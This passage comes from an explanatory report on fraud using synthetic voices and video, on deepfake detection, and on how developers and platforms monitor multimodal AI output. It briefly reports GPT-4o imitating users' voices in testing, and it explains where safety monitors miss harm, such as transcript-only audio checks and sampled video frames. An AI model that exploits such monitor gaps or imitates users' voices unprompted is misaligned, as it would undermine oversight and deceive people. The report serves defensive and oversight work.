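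Nobody seems to have published a proper test of whether voice detection reduces fraud losses. Such a test would compare banks or telephone networks that introduced detection with similar ones that didn't, and check whether losses fell or moved to another channel.

### Calling back on a known number

The most useful defence against impersonation is for the recipient of a request for money to end the conversation and contact the supposed sender on a number they already had before acting on it. This works for email, voice and video, and better generators don't weaken it because nobody has to judge whether a recording is real. If Fideuram's chairman had rung Intesa's chief executive, the fraud would very likely have ended there.

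Phoning to check a request offers little protection if the number came from the request itself. In the American indictment, the fake chief executive told victims to contact the lawyers, so an employee who did reached another member of the gang. The Fideuram chairman received what seemed like independent confirmation from a supposed lawyer, but the lawyer had called him. A fraudster could also defeat the check by taking over the real person's telephone number, which is known as SIM swapping. The FBI received 971 complaints about SIM swapping in 2025, compared with 24,768 about business email compromise, so this weakness is real but seems fairly rare.

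For large payments, the cost of a callback is trivial. If it takes ten minutes of an employee's time at $60 an hour, it costs $10. The smallest loss that Information Age lists from the American case is $2.7 million, at a bank in Rhode Island. If callbacks always worked, they would pay for themselves when as few as one in 270,000 payments of that size was fraudulent. They are harder to justify for small payments, and employees would soon start skipping them if a company required one for every invoice.

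A check question, like the one at Ferrari, is quicker and works during the call. The answer has to be something the fraudster can't find online or in stolen emails, which rules out birthdays and most office news. Families can agree on a password in advance for the same purpose, though a frightened parent may forget to ask for it.

Requiring a second person to approve a payment helps only if that person checks independently. At Fideuram, the finance director took part but relied on the chairman's word. If no one may waive the check, however senior or hurried, a demand for secrecy also becomes a warning sign. Banner Press, a local American newspaper, reports similar FBI advice to the public to "Take a Beat" before handing over money or personal information.

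None of this does much to prevent investment fraud, where the AI-related losses are largest. The victim has no known number to call, because the scammer isn't posing as a colleague or relative. The closest equivalent is looking up the company with a financial regulator, but someone who has spent weeks in friendly conversation with a supposed adviser may see no need.

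## What does this imply for overseeing multimodal AI systems?

Detection scores are of little use to a company overseeing its own AI system. The company already knows that an AI made the output and needs to find out whether the output is harmful or false. The scores matter more to a platform, bank or newsroom that receives material from unknown sources. In those settings, error rates vary so much across media that each medium needs its own threshold and validation, and sometimes a different kind of check.

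### Three separate tasks

Oversight can mean detecting whether an AI made a piece of content, identifying which system or account made it, or assessing whether it breaks a rule, endangers someone or misleads people. Benchmarks for passive detectors measure only how well software does the first of these.

Knowing whether content is AI-generated reveals almost nothing about whether it is harmful. A perfect origin detector would flag every clip from a video generator, whether it was a birthday greeting or a fake evacuation order. It would also pass harmful material that people had made without AI. Even a flawless detector of voice clones would not have stopped the Maire Tecnimont fraud, because the callers apparently spoke in ordinary human voices.

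Knowing whether a file is AI-generated doesn't establish whether its claims are true, since an accurate article can use a generated picture and a genuine photograph can have a false caption. Pangram's high detection rate for AI text therefore doesn't measure how often that text is accurate. Checking a claim usually requires evidence from outside the file, such as other footage of the same street.

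Synthetic origin and harm overlap most in impersonation. If a recording sounds like a chief executive, evidence that the voice is synthetic is a good reason for suspicion. But a detector would give the same result for an announcement the executive had approved, so someone still has to check whether the executive consented.

### What a developer has that an outsider lacks

Attributing a clip can be simple for the developer whose model generated it, even when it is impossible for everyone else. A developer that runs its own model can log who asked for what and what the model produced, search its stored outputs, and check for watermarks using keys it holds. Someone who finds the clip on social media may have only the file, a caption and an anonymous account name.

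The developer can also check an output before anyone sees it. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), which explains how the company tested and restricted its video generator, describes checks at two points. Classifiers examine the prompt and can stop the system from making the video. Other software, including a reasoning model that OpenAI trained on its content policies, examines the finished video and can block it.

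Live conversation leaves less time for safety checks. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers voice models that listen and speak at once. Software checks both sides of the conversation as it unfolds and can interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message or end the call. By then the user may have heard part of the reply, so this protects users less than a check that finishes before the reply starts.

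Developers can even monitor the model's internal state. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) describes a checker for video that people watch while the model is still producing it. The checker reads the generator's internal state, which separated harmful segments from harmless ones far better than the compressed video the model was about to output. Its false alarm rate is uncertain because the test had only 225 harmless streams. One wrong interruption among them is a rate of 0.4%, but the true rate could then be anywhere from 0.08% to 2.47%. Across a million harmless streams, that is between 800 and about 25,000 wrong interruptions.

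All these advantages depend on who runs the model. The open generator in that study comes with no filter, and there is no reference to a safety check in any of its 71 code, configuration and documentation files. When somebody runs such a model at home, its developer has no logs and cannot block anything.

Some developers avoid difficult judgements by restricting what their products can do. In testing, GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 voice model, occasionally replied in an imitation of the user's voice. According to DailyAI's *GPT-4o system card highlights weird voice assistant risks*, OpenAI limited the model to preset voices and built a separate classifier to check that each reply used one of them. Checking a voice against a short list of approved ones is much easier than judging whether an unknown voice is synthetic. Sora 2 launched with a block on videos of real people who had not opted in. Google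 DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (May 2026) reports that the video model can change what people say in existing footage, but that Google was withholding the feature while it studied the risks.

A developer usually can't see how people use an output after release. A generated clip of a flooded street is harmless in a film but could cause panic if presented as news. OpenAI acknowledges that some deception depends heavily on context and that classifiers can't easily detect it. The platform hosting the clip can see its caption, the complaints about it and how fast it is spreading, but may not know where it came from.

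### How well software judges harm

A safety classifier estimates whether content breaks a policy, such as a ban on graphic violence. Several recent ones cover all four media in a single model. *OmniGuard* (2025), for example, names the rule that an item breaks and explains the verdict in writing. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) reports an average score of 92.4% for recognising harmful requests in tests that involved images. For recognising harmful responses, it averaged only 70.6% in the image tests and 75.0% in the text tests. A developer that checks outputs depends more on recognising harmful responses, so the 92.4% figure overstates how well the classifier would work for that purpose.

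The most detailed company figures for generated video come from OpenAI's Sora 2. OpenAI collected thousands of prompts designed to produce forbidden material, ran them through a version of the generator that doesn't refuse requests, and tested its safety software on the results. The share of unsafe clips the software blocked ranged from 95.1% for violence and gore to 99.7% for self-harm. The share of harmless clips it correctly passed ranged from 94.6% for self-harm to 99.1% for extremism and hate. The self-harm check therefore blocked the largest share of both unsafe and harmless clips.

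Even with rates this high, many blocks would be wrong if violations were rare. If 1% of clips broke the rule on violence, only about 24% of the clips blocked for violence would actually break it. Ordinary use probably causes fewer false blocks than this, since many harmless clips in a test of hostile prompts are likely to be borderline. OpenAI did not publish a rate for ordinary use or say whether people or software decided which clips were unsafe.

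For voice, the GPT-Live card scores the models' own replies. OpenAI chose recordings of real conversations in which the previous voice models had not responded ideally. On requests about illicit behaviour, the safety score rose from 0.74 for the old model to 0.97 for GPT-Live-1. On emotional reliance, where a user may become too dependent on the assistant, it fell from 0.88 to 0.82, not a statistically significant change. In a second test, which used synthetic speech, GPT-Live-1 scored between 0.84 for mental health and 1.00 for hate. Neither test measures how often the software that monitors calls would catch a bad reply.

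Google's cards are much less informative. The Gemini Omni Flash card mentions filters and a SynthID watermark but has no safety figures. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) lists six kinds of content the voice model should not produce, then refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for risks and safeguards. Nobody outside the two companies can use these documents to tell whose voice or video system is safer.

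### What transcripts leave out

Many audio checks transcribe speech and run a language classifier on the transcript, which discards the tone, the speaker's apparent age and identity, and any other sounds. If a voice assistant replied in a clone of the user's voice, the transcript would look normal. A transcript also would not show the faults that Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card* lists for its live translator, whose voices may change gender or stay stuck on one speaker when several people are talking.

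The best evidence on how much this matters comes from TikTok, because it uses real traffic. In *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a moderation model on about 45,500 items for sexual content and 117,400 for violence, in more than 100 languages. At least three people labelled each item. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing would score about 0.12 for sexual content and 0.08 for violence, which are the shares of items that broke the rules.

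| What the model received | Sexual content | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.447 | 0.559 |
| Audio, main model left unchanged | 0.488 | 0.562 |
| Audio, full model retrained | 0.554 | 0.580 |

Audio clearly helped with sexual content, although more than half of the gain came only after retraining. For violence, the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Ye and colleagues also can't tell whether the audio model used tone and background sound or avoided transcription mistakes.

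Better transcription did not improve moderation, however. The researchers trained two versions of their model with the same budget, one with more emphasis on transcription. That version got 20% of words or characters wrong in a multilingual test, compared with 30% for the other, but it was worse at moderation, scoring 0.459 for sexual content against the other's 0.565.

Other studies report larger benefits from analysing sound as well as words, but their tests exaggerate them. For *Beyond Content*, Ba, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected 32,561 English clips, including 6,728 in which the words were harmless and only the delivery was toxic. Their detector scored 83 out of 100 (F1) at recognising toxic delivery, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 20 and GPT-4o Audio less than 1. But the collection counts sarcasm and a frightening tone as toxic, though many platforms would allow them. Much of the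 toxic speech was also synthetic, while the safe clips seem to be mostly real recordings, so the detector could partly be recognising synthetic speech rather than toxicity. On an older collection whose labels depend only on the words, the detector's balanced accuracy was 72%, only slightly above GPT-4o Audio's 69%.

A voice and the words it speaks can break a rule together even when neither would alone. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) gives the example of a public figure's voice combined with misinformation. Its system uses one model to examine the sound and another to read the transcript, then applies rules to the two results. On the researchers' own speech test, the system identified both parts correctly 83% of the time, compared with 36% for Gemini 3 and 29% for GPT-Audio.

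That test favours AudioGuard, because Kang and colleagues kept only unsafe clips that transcript checks had missed. General-purpose models may also decline to name a speaker, since OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* treats speaker identification as a risk. The gap was much smaller on four collections from other teams, where AudioGuard scored 74% to 95% and Gemini 3 scored 68% to 90%. Kang and colleagues' published figures for clips made with ElevenLabs can't both be right, because they show 89% accuracy on sound and content together but 79% on sound alone.

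Adding audio can also make a check worse. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) built 24,000 spoken dialogues, each with one unsafe turn, and asked several audio-capable language models to rate how safe the dialogues were. The audio contained evidence that the words lacked, but combining it with a transcript helped some models and interfered with others. A developer would have to test whether the combination helps.

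### What sampled frames leave out

Video checks often look at a few still frames. If something harmful appears briefly between two of them, checking more frames will find it. That doesn't work when the harm lies in the movement or the order of events. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (2026) found that people objected to single frames from such clips about as rarely as to frames from control clips (5.4% and 4.6%).

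Safety benchmarks can have the same blind spot. To measure how often video generators produce harmful clips, *VMDT* (2025) shows GPT-4o ten evenly spaced frames from each clip. A generator could score well while producing clips whose harm is visible only in motion. OpenAI's checks for Sora 2 also use frames and audio transcripts, along with written descriptions of the scene. Those descriptions might capture movement, but not if they are made from the same frames.

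### A review queue of a million items

Platforms that don't know where their material comes from still need to detect its origin. Suppose such a platform receives a million items in each medium, and 1% (10,000) are synthetic. The table applies the error rates from earlier sections to these items, along with 35.9%, the lowest equal error rate that any of the nine detectors achieved on DF26.

| Medium | Published error rates | Synthetic items flagged | Genuine items flagged | Flags that are correct |
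|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 97% recall, 0.01% false positives (a Google model, from Desai and colleagues) | 9,700 | 99 | 99% |
| Images | 58% recall, 1% false positives (BitMind, 2024 social media images) | 5,800 | 9,900 | 37% |
| Speech, 14 public test sets | 1.454% equal error rate (*Teffic-Audio*) | 9,855 | 14,395 | 41% |
| Speech, newer voices | 28.98% equal error rate (best model on VoxENES) | 7,102 | 286,902 | 2.4% |
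| Video | 35.9% equal error rate (best detector on DF26) | 6,410 | 355,410 | 1.8% |

At 30 seconds per flag, people could review the text queue in about 80 hours. The video queue would take about 3,000 hours, nearly all of it spent on genuine clips.

Running a detector at its equal error rate is impractical when fakes are this rare, because that threshold produces far too many false alarms. The published figures don't cover stricter thresholds, but we can make a rough estimate by assuming that the scores for real and fake items follow bell curves of equal width. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the better speech detector would still catch about 90% of the fakes, and about 90% of its flags would be correct. The video detector would catch less than 1% of the fakes, and 8% of its flags would be correct. These numbers are approximate because real scores often depart from bell curves at the extremes,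 but they do show that a stricter threshold can make a detector usable only if it is already good at distinguishing fakes from real items.

The tests behind the rows differ too much in age and difficulty to rank the media. The table is better read as a warning about what can happen when a platform installs published software without checking it on its own material.

### Thresholds, retesting and reviewers

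A system that handles several media needs a separate threshold for each one, because a score of 0.9 from a text detector can mean something very different from a 0.9 from a video detector. The test material should come from the platform's own uploads, after its usual compression, and the sample must be large. To be 95% confident that a false positive rate is below 0.1%, a platform would need to test about 3,000 genuine items and get no false flags.

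One test per medium may not be enough. The TikTok model's average transcription error across 18 languages was 13.5%, but its error for Arabic was 45.5%, about twice that of a competing model. Ye and colleagues point out that filtering training data for quality can remove noisy recordings and less common languages, which are often the hardest cases for moderators.

Platforms also have to retest their detectors whenever popular generators change, which now happens too often for an annual review to be enough. In the second half of 2026, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists new or updated cards for a music generator in July, a video model in August, speech models in September, an image model in October and another video model in November. A platform could keep a fixed set of genuine items to measure false alarms and add output from each new generator to measure recall.

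Human reviewers should work on questions that people can answer. If people with the same error rates as the DF26 volunteers checked the whole video queue, and their mistakes were unrelated to the software's, they would correctly confirm about 3,400 of the 6,410 synthetic clips but also mark about 85,000 genuine clips as synthetic. The review would take thousands of hours, and only 3.8% of the clips they marked as synthetic would actually be synthetic.

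People seem to be much better at recognising harm. When Ivry and Watanabe asked five people to judge 160 of the spoken dialogues, the raters on average caught 97% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 15% of the safe ones. GPT-4o wrote the unsafe turns on request, so real cases may be subtler. Still, reviewers probably use their time better by deciding whether a clip breaks a rule than by guessing whether an AI made it. They can also do things software can't, such as phoning the person who appears in a video or considering an appeal.

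Where detection is weak, checking with the source can provide better evidence. A newsroom can ask for the original camera file, and a bank can call the customer back. Such checks help less with sorting a large queue. If 30% of the genuine videos in the example arrived with a valid camera record and the platform skipped them, the detector would still wrongly flag about 249,000 of the remaining genuine videos.

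### Detectors, provenance or effects

Researchers and companies disagree about where to put most of their effort. Lisena, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Future-proofing deepfake detection by integrating audio, video, and text*, want better detectors that examine sound, picture and words together. They argue that software limited to one medium often fails on new methods and misses hybrid fakes, such as a cloned voice over real footage. Only detectors can work on output from generators whose operators refuse to cooperate, but a combined detector still has to keep up with new generators, as the *MOZAIC* results showed.

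Supporters of provenance would rather establish where content came from than infer it from traces. OpenAI says it invested in provenance for Sora 2 because misuse of a person's likeness depends so much on context. It attaches signed records to every video and puts a visible moving watermark on downloads. This approach doesn't weaken as generators become more realistic. It fails when open models produce unmarked output or platforms strip out the records, and OpenAI itself writes that no single solution exists.

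A third option is to judge content by its effects rather than its origin. TikTok's moderation model works this way in the tests above, since it checks for sexual or violent material rather than signs of AI. This avoids having to decide whether content is AI-generated, which detectors often get wrong, and leaves harmless AI videos alone. It is less suitable when the rule concerns origin, as it does for a school that bans AI essays or a streaming service that labels AI music. It also depends on recognising harm, and a convincing fake news clip may contain nothing that a safety classifier would flag.

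For a developer monitoring its own model, the priority is to judge the effects of the model's outputs, using logs and watermarks to trace misuse afterwards. A platform can combine the approaches by first selecting items that would be harmful if they were fake, such as clips that show a real person or claim to show a real event, and then checking the origin of only those. This would also make detectors' flags more reliable, provided that fakes are more common in the smaller group. If 20% of the selected items were synthetic instead of 1%, the share of flags that were correct would rise from 41% to 94% for the better speech detector and from 1.8% to 31% for the video detector, without any change to the detectors themselves.
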